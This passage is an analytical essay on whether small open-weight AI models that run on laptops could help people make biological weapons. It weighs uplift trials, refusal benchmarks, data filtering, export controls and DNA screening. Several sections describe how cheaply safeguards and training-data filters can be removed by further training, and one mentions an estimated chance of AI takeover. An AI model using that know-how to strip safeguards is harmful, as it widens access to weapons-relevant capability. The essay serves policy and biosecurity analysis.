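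The person who scored 56 matters more than the averages because an attack needs only one capable person. A model that greatly helps one person in ten could be dangerous even if it is useless to the rest. The high scorer may have known more at the start or asked better questions. With ten people in the group, one high score is compatible with anywhere from well under 1% to more than 40% of people being able to score that high with the model.

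Beam's lower average may also reflect its refusals. On a separate test, it refused almost two-thirds of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most slightly more than a third. Reflection's description of the trial does not mention using a version of Beam without safeguards, so Beam may have been able to help but refused. Such refusals are less reassuring than they would be in a closed model because people who download Beam can modify it.

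Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its rules means the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A dangerous model would therefore still be rated "Limited" if similar models were equally dangerous.

### Refusals, and what is left without them

Many capable people could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model at little cost, as RAND found with the models it tested in 2026. Tests of whether a published model refuses harmful requests are therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could get from it.

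*BioTIER* (2026), a test from SecureBio, checks whether models refuse 398 high-risk biology requests without also refusing 144 harmless ones. Of the 52 models tested, the closed ones with the strongest safeguards refused most reliably. Gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the high-risk requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models. Gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a laptop, refused 37.1%, and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%.

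When Reflection ran the same test, gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the requests. The published weights had not changed, so the 14-point difference probably comes from how the two teams ran or scored the test. Beam refused 64.6%, and Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 77.1%. Refusals may deter someone who is curious or acting on impulse, but they are unlikely to deter someone who has planned an attack for months.

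RAND's own study looked at capability as well as safeguards. Its main public finding is Guerra's statement that the models were "quite comparable" to frontier models, but she gave no model names, sizes or scores, so readers cannot tell from her account whether any of the models fits on a personal computer. In August 2026 she told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the frontier models have not crossed most of the thresholds either.

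The test closest to the laptop argument is the one for Apertus 1.5, published in October 2026. The developers questioned both sizes of the model in five languages, with and without safeguards, and reported that the models added nothing to what is on the web (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). They also gave Spiez Lab, a Swiss government laboratory, early access to test the models for knowledge of weapons.

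This is useful evidence about one kind of home model. However, the developers did the testing themselves, covered only the cases they tried by hand, and did not test for biological or nuclear weapons. Apertus is also weak for its size. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, are still less capable than other open-weight models. A reassuring result for Apertus 70B therefore does not carry over to a stronger model such as Qwen 3.8 27B, even though Qwen is less than half the size.

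The two sizes of Apertus offer a rough check on how much size matters. On the full Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers biology, chemistry and cyber security, the 8B model scored 53.4% and the 70B model, with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 56.9%. A multiple-choice test with published questions is a crude measure, but this result gives little support to the idea that a model becomes harmless once it is small enough for a cheap laptop.

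La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026) covers a report in which a group called Crimson Flare examined modified models that run offline and argued that they could make sensitive knowledge easier to reach. According to the article, the report does not establish that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with AI alone, because that person would still need practical knowledge and equipment.

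### How few developers run these tests

Most developers of open-weight models publish much less than OpenAI, Reflection or the Apertus team. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers still rely on testing methods designed for closed models, which miss risks that arise once anyone can change the model. They proposed four approaches suited to open weights and checked which ones developers had followed for each family. Developers had followed all four for only one family, and none for most families.

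Hardly anyone has tested whether small models help with weapons. The missing tests are not evidence that these models are dangerous, but they are a reason to be careful about saying there is no evidence that the models help. Two models in the table fit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The published manual test of Apertus 8B left out biological weapons, and the result for gpt-oss-20b covers only whether it refuses.

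### The argument from dates

Without direct tests, people can estimate what a home model might do from the dates on which closed models reached the same general level. The argument goes like this:

1. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction.
2. Models that fit on a gaming card match the best closed models after about six to twelve months.
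3. Gaming cards have therefore been able to run models of that general level since some time between November 2025 and May 2026.
4. Unless someone has tested those models and found them harmless, nobody can rule out significant help from them either.

Within weeks of the announcement, Greenblatt discussed what it meant for open-weight models in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He noted that Anthropic was worried specifically about biological weapons, although its formal definition also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The argument from dates therefore has very little bearing on nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is obtaining fissile material.

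The table shows when home computers would reach three levels under different lags. The two-year column is for readers who agree with Brundage that personal hardware is years behind.

| Level of closed model | Reached | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 | May 2027 |
| Models in the laboratory trial | about July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
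| A leading model released now | December 2026 | June 2027 | December 2027 | December 2028 |

If home computers lag the best models by six to twelve months, they already run models of Opus 4's general level. This fits Epoch AI's index, on which a model small enough for a gaming card matched Opus 4 in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4's release. If the lag is two years, home computers will reach that level in about five months. The lag offers lasting reassurance only if it is much longer than two years or keeps growing.

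Step 1 is the weakest part of the argument, because Anthropic was only uncertain about Opus 4, and that uncertainty is not evidence that a small model is dangerous.

The same reasoning is more reassuring when applied to the 2026 laboratory trial. Its participants used the leading closed models of mid-2025 and got no clear benefit. If home models have now reached that general level, the best available evidence suggests that they would give a novice at a laboratory bench little help. They might help even less than the closed models did, because small models make more mistakes and know fewer facts.

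The trial offers only limited reassurance because it was small, included only novices and tested a single generation of models. Models from 2026 give better laboratory advice than those tested. If models that run on gaming graphics cards trail the leading models by six to twelve months, they would match today's leaders during 2027. Researchers would then need a new trial to judge fairly what a home model can do.

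### Why general scores are a weak guide to biology

The lag in step 2 comes from tests of general ability, mostly science questions, mathematics, programming and conversation. Anthropic's concern about Opus 4 came from tests of knowledge and planning related to biological weapons. A small model could match Opus 4 on the general tests and still do worse on the biological weapons tests.

In Reflection's results, models' rankings varied widely between tests, even within biology. Beam came first on questions about human pathogens, eighth on molecular biology and 11th on both software tasks. Kimi K3 led on molecular biology and advanced research problems, but not on virology. If one biology test predicts another this unreliably, a general index is unlikely to predict biology results any better.

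However, one comparison suggests that general test scores can be a good guide to a model's ability in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related text in the early training of gpt-oss to make it less risky, and expected this to make the model worse at biology. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that had no such reduction and scored about the same on general tests. The two also scored about the same on biology, so leaving out half the text did little to weaken gpt-oss. But both models come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training, so they may resemble each other more than a small Qwen model resembles Claude.

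General scores also don't show how poorly small models recall rare facts, so the index could overstate how useful a 27-billion-parameter model would be in laboratory work. The size of any overstatement depends on how well the model's training text covered biology, which developers seldom disclose.

Biology tests are also imperfect measures of risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, which writes many of these tests, calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

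Still, a direct biology score would be better than a guess based on a general one. SecureBio's written tests are automated and cheap to run, so a developer or a government institute could try them on the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card, with and without safeguards and in the compressed versions people use. Low scores would be reassuring, but high scores would refute the claim that small models know too little to matter.

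### Specialised biology models

The laptop argument is about models trained on general text. Specialised biology models learn from protein or genetic sequences instead, and scientists use them for tasks such as designing proteins and developing vaccines. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 biological tools, including such models, released worldwide since 2019.

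Size offers very little protection against the misuse of specialised models, because many fit on one consumer graphics card, though some are much larger. The downloadable version of ESM3, a protein model, has 1.4 billion parameters, which take less than 3 GB even at 16 bits each. A model trained only on protein sequences can be small because it doesn't have to store general knowledge or human languages. Premise 2 is false for the models that fit, since they already run on current hardware.

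The main barrier to using specialised models has been the expertise they require. A specialised model usually comes as code and files with no chat window. The user has to choose the right tool, install it, prepare data in the right format and judge whether the output makes sense. A language model working as an agent might do some of this for someone who can't.

In a study published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues at RAND tested how well agents can do this, using seven leading language models, some closed and some open-weight. In one part, the agents answered questions about which tool suits a given function, and many scored around 80%. Every model was less accurate when the question described a realistic research situation and the agent had to work out which function was needed.

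In the other part, the agents tried to operate two tools, including ESM3, on simplified tasks. They had to navigate each tool's code, work out what information it needed and run it. The agents could do this, but most did not succeed every time. They often failed because they made mistakes in handling data or working without supervision, not because they lacked biological knowledge. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told.

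Closed models often refused these tasks, or the company's filters blocked them, especially when the tasks involved viruses, so open-weight models are more relevant to misuse than their scores alone would suggest. But Lee and colleagues tested leading models. Small models tend to be least reliable on long, unsupervised work with many steps, so an agent running entirely on a laptop would probably fail more often than the agents in the study.

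The RAND team concludes that agents might help non-experts use these tools, and that researchers should test the agents' design abilities more directly. The study shows that agents have some access to specialised models, but it did not test for uplift, meaning whether people achieve more with an agent than without one.

Access counts as uplift only if it raises someone's chance of completing the whole task. A specialised model's prediction may be wrong, and checking it takes laboratory work that the agent cannot do. A novice who gets a tool running still has to know what to ask it, judge whether to believe the answer, and overcome the remaining practical obstacles. A trained scientist could often have run the tool without the agent, so the agent mainly saves time. People with good laboratory skills but little computing experience probably have the most to gain.

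High scores for the specialised models can also be misleading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model can pass some sequence-based tests by picking up simple statistical patterns, such as sequence length, without any deeper grasp of biology. A test that is hard for one model may be trivial for another.

Guerra is nevertheless more worried about open biology tools and data than about those held by drug companies. She told Axios that much of what companies produce is proprietary, so access is already restricted, whereas universities and research institutes often publish their work for anyone to use. Once someone has downloaded a small specialised model, its developer can do little to restrict its use, and a home computer should be able to run it.

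## Rented computers, release decisions and controls on materials

The fourth premise, that a person without the right machine has no other private way to run a capable model, depends almost entirely on the word "private", because anyone with a few hundred dollars can run even the largest open-weight models on a cloud company's computers. But the company then has a record of the customer and may be able to see what the customer does.

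### Three ways to run the same model

A person can run an open-weight model on their own computer, install it on a rented server, or use a hosted service, where a company runs the model and users send it questions over the internet.

| Way of running it | Cost | Largest model | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machine | About $1,300 for an ordinary laptop, up to about $30,000 for the top Mac Studio | About 20 billion parameters on the laptop, 800 billion on the Mac Studio | Nobody sees the questions unless someone examines the machine |
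| Rented server | Roughly $30 to $80 an hour for the largest models | Any published model, including Kimi K3 | The cloud company knows who is paying and for what hardware, but does not usually read the questions |
| Hosted service | Usually cents for a long answer | Any model the host offers | The host handles every question and answer, and can filter or record them |

The rental figures use the prices assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which are $4 an hour for an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and $5 for the newer H200. A server with eight H100s would cost $32 an hour and has 640 GB of memory, enough for GLM-5.2 or the full DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits per parameter. The Mac Studio that holds the same models costs as much as renting that server continuously for 39 days. Kimi K3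 would fit on 16 H200s at $80 an hour, while four Mac Studios with enough memory for it would cost about $119,000.

A hosted service is cheaper because many customers share the same machines and pay only for the tokens they use. It also takes no more skill to use than any other chatbot.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the largest open-weight models are still hard to misuse, because running and modifying them takes substantial computing and expertise. The option of renting computers weakens the point about computing. Expertise is a better barrier, but someone who only wants answers needs much less of it than someone who wants to retrain a model. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that one skilled team can modify a model and share the result with everyone.

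### How much of the barrier is visibility

A company that hosts an open-weight model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Claude. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes these abilities as advantages of keeping a model behind a company's own service. But any company may host a published model and set its own rules, so the developer's standards do not automatically apply.

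A company that rents out servers usually sees less. It knows who is paying, which machines they use and for how long, but it generally promises not to look at customers' data. Its records would probably help police reconstruct what someone did more than they would help prevent it. When people run a model at home, no company sees their questions. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signs, such as patterns of misuse on similar closed models, but accept that these don't fully make up for the missing information.

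The laptop argument conflates the cost of computing with the cost of privacy. Renting a computer to run GLM-5.2 costs about $32 an hour. Running it without involving a company requires a computer that costs nearly $30,000, so most of that money pays for privacy. Anyone who owns a suitable gaming card can already run Qwen 3.8 27B privately.

People without a powerful computer can therefore still run a large model, so Premise 4 is roughly true only if it means that they cannot do so privately. Even then, the host's ability to see their activity adds little protection if it does no monitoring.

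### Filtering the training text

If hardware is not a dependable barrier, developers can leave hazardous material out of the model's training text. Further training can remove a model's refusals, but removing them does not expose facts the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched every training document for a list of technical terms related to biological threats. About 8% of documents contained at least two, and in one version of the method a small language model then judged which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as chance on one form of a test of weapons-related biology knowledge, and no worse than an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

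The filtered models also resisted later training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not a lot, but argue that getting good text to train on is harder. The fairly harmless test questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, the filter protects mainly because data and expertise are scarce, and the price of computing adds very little protection.

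A filtered model can still use hazardous information from a document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document could also read it without a model. This is a fair point about a single document, but it is less convincing when the useful information is scattered across many papers that a novice would struggle to combine.

OpenAI's gpt-oss lost little ability in biology after the company halved the biology text in its early training, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that results depend on how developers filter the text, and that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic. Results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish what they removed.

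Filtering has done less well in specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, without viral proteins. The larger models became clearly worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. Restoring the lost ability took about $80 of computing for the largest model and almost none for the smallest. If general language models follow the same pattern, filtering will be easiest to undo in the small models that people run at home.

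Researchers are trying to make the effect last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also trained the model to do badly on the unwanted subject. Restoring a 1-billion-parameter model's grasp of medical text then took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. At that rate, retraining that had cost $100 would cost $2,000, which would still not stop a determined group. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which steers the unwanted knowledge into particular parameters that the developer can then erase. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the version with those parameters erased.

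*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories already do some basic data filtering. It proposes removing individual tokens, because filters that drop whole documents also remove a lot of harmless text.

*Position* (2026) objects that governments could use the same methods for censorship, since a historical event could be removed as easily as a dangerous technique. If developers published the categories of text they remove, but not the text itself, such censorship would be easier to detect.

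Developers of small models would probably lose few customers by filtering their training data, because few people choose a small model for its knowledge of virology. Filtering would remove the kind of detailed fact that small models already retain poorly, but leave their reasoning ability intact.

### Testing before release, and withholding weights

A developer can also test a finished model and keep its weights private if it turns out to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues recommend testing how capable a skilled outsider could make the model by modifying it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would also set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add protections after release.

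Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers publish green-zone models, restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models. Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Security partners examined the model first, then customers got access through Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai published the weights last. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly a developer's account of its own good practice.

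The framework may call for too little testing of small models. It covers models close to the frontier and recommends lighter testing for those well below it. This saves effort, but developers could miss a small model that is behind the frontier but still dangerous, unless they also test it against a fixed level of capability.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang (2026) quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and proposes that developers state in advance what kind of attacker they are testing for, including that person's skills, knowledge, money and time. This would not prove a model safe, but it would prevent a reassuring result for novices from being applied to trained biologists.

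Withholding weights also fails if another company publishes an equally capable model. CFG warned in 2025 that one developer could freely publish what another considered too dangerous. Zhang notes that government bodies regard restricting the release of the most capable models as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release. One developer's restraint can still give governments and laboratories time to improve their defences, though a delay of, say, six months is much less useful if they don't use it for that.

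In the United States, review of AI models before release is voluntary. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review and a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. Separate government agreements with the major American laboratories also cover biological and chemical weapons. Neither the order nor the agreements bind a foreign developer such as Moonshot.

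### Why compute thresholds miss small models

Some rules classify models by the amount of computing used to train them rather than by capability tests. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Developers of models above this threshold have extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

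With 15 trillion training tokens, as for Llama 3, the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives:

| Model size | Training computation | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 7% |
| 32 billion | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 29% |
| 405 billion | 36 × 10^24 FLOP | 365% |

A 32-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is far above it, although much smaller newer models do better on many tests.

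Distillation adds very little to the total. DeepSeek trained its small models on about 800,000 examples. If each had 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or one part in 6,500 of the threshold. This training probably accounts for most of the 15-point improvement that DeepSeek's version of Qwen showed on GPQA Diamond. The computing used to train the teacher model does not count towards the student's total, although the student benefits from it.

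The threshold does have a practical advantage over capability tests, because a developer can calculate the figure before training the model. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above it. For small models, the rule's usefulness depends on regulators using that power, and they would need capability tests to know when to use it.

### Export controls and customer checks

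On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government could bring about this shutdown because the models ran on machines that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have disabled copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

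Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. One possible point is the supply of advanced chips. A foreign company that cannot buy enough of them will find it harder to train a large model, and other developers will have one fewer strong model to distil. But chip controls would not affect models already published or gaming cards that people already own. American controls also cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained.

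Cloud companies could check their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. But a reporting rule for training would miss people who rent a server only to ask a model questions.

An identity check also does not reveal a customer's intentions, and inspecting what customers run more closely would expose the confidential work of many legitimate users. Defenders of customer checks can reply that a reliable record of who rented a machine may deter some people and would help investigators. The checks would be most useful for models such as Kimi K3, which hardly anyone can run at home, and would not help with models that run on a laptop.

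### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Controls on materials apply wherever a model runs. A company that sells made-to-order DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks would obstruct someone who got help from a laptop model just as much as someone who used a textbook.

According to techyes, an anonymous news site, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the AI leaders who signed an open letter asking Congress to require such screening. They have a commercial reason to prefer rules for DNA companies over rules for AI companies. But Greenblatt, who is willing to criticise AI companies, also wants much better screening.

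Screening protects only against attacks that require ordered DNA, and a law in one country does not bind suppliers elsewhere. Lists of dangerous sequences also need updating as research advances. Screening can still stop some attacks, but these gaps are reasons to add other measures. Existing controls on precursors and fissile material serve the same purpose for chemical and nuclear weapons.

RAND's 2026 plan, which Axios summarises, combines nine measures. They include restricting access to dangerous information and materials, looking for early signs of misuse, and preparing public health services so well that an attack looks less worthwhile. RAND would also restrict the most sensitive biological data used to train specialised models. This could slow medical research, so Guerra, the plan's lead author, proposes tiered access so that legitimate scientists can still use the data.

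### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The letter defending open weights gained signatories quickly. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies when it appeared on 24 July, and CBS News later reported more than 70. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave a total of 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later signatories. He read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits, and he thought it was reasonable to worry about these after what had happened to Claude Fable 5.

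The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. Open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its faults and develop protections. The signatories want those protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", instead of assuming that closed systems are safer. The letter's text on Microsoft's website also concedes that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse.

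Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a mistake is small or a company can correct it. It is much riskier for biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. But a rule based only on imagined harms could block almost any useful model.

Amodei replied days later and disputed the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. CBS News quotes him as writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." Both sides are partly right, since outside researchers can study an open model much more closely but cannot make everyone who has a copy install the fixes they find. Amodei supports compulsory testing of capable models, open or closed, so his disagreement with the letter is mostly about who decides that a model is safe to publish. Both sides also have money at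 stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services that open models need.

### Weighing deaths against benefits

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Testing with SecureBio suggested that a model had reached that level by April 2025, years earlier than most of the experts expected. With compulsory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

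A yearly chance of 0.3% means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years. These are experts' guesses about something too rare to measure, so the fivefold increase is more informative than the exact percentages. The fall to 0.4% may be too optimistic for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Screening and other controls on materials would then have to provide more of the protection.

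Also in 2025, Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world that had only well-protected closed models of the same ability. In most years nobody would die, but a rare pandemic could kill tens of millions. He put COVID-19 deaths at about 30 million and thought the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives an average of 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 requires about 0.33 points.

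Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. He still thought releasing the models would probably do more good than harm, because he saw about a 30% chance that AI systems would eventually take control from humans, and open weights let researchers outside AI companies study how to prevent this. They also help the public see what AI can do. Given the deaths and the uncertainty, he decided not to campaign for such releases, and advised people mainly worried about an AI takeover not to campaign against them.

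His conclusion depends heavily on how much open weights help safety research, which nobody has measured. He accepts that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. One critic replied that safety researchers hardly used the full-size DeepSeek models and worked instead with much smaller models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, withholding the largest models would do little harm to safety research. But the small models, which would then provide most of the research benefit, are also the ones people can run privately at home.

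Greenblatt also supports release only up to a certain level of danger. He wants any company that publishes such a model to at least filter out virology data and argue publicly for better DNA screening. He expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research, and probably once they can speed up the development of new biological weapons.

Experts also disagree about how an attack would come about. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur, and describes two hypothetical scenarios. Events could eventually show whether the paper identified the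 right mistakes, but a single attack would be little evidence of whether the Forecasting Research Institute's experts or Greenblatt estimated the probabilities correctly.
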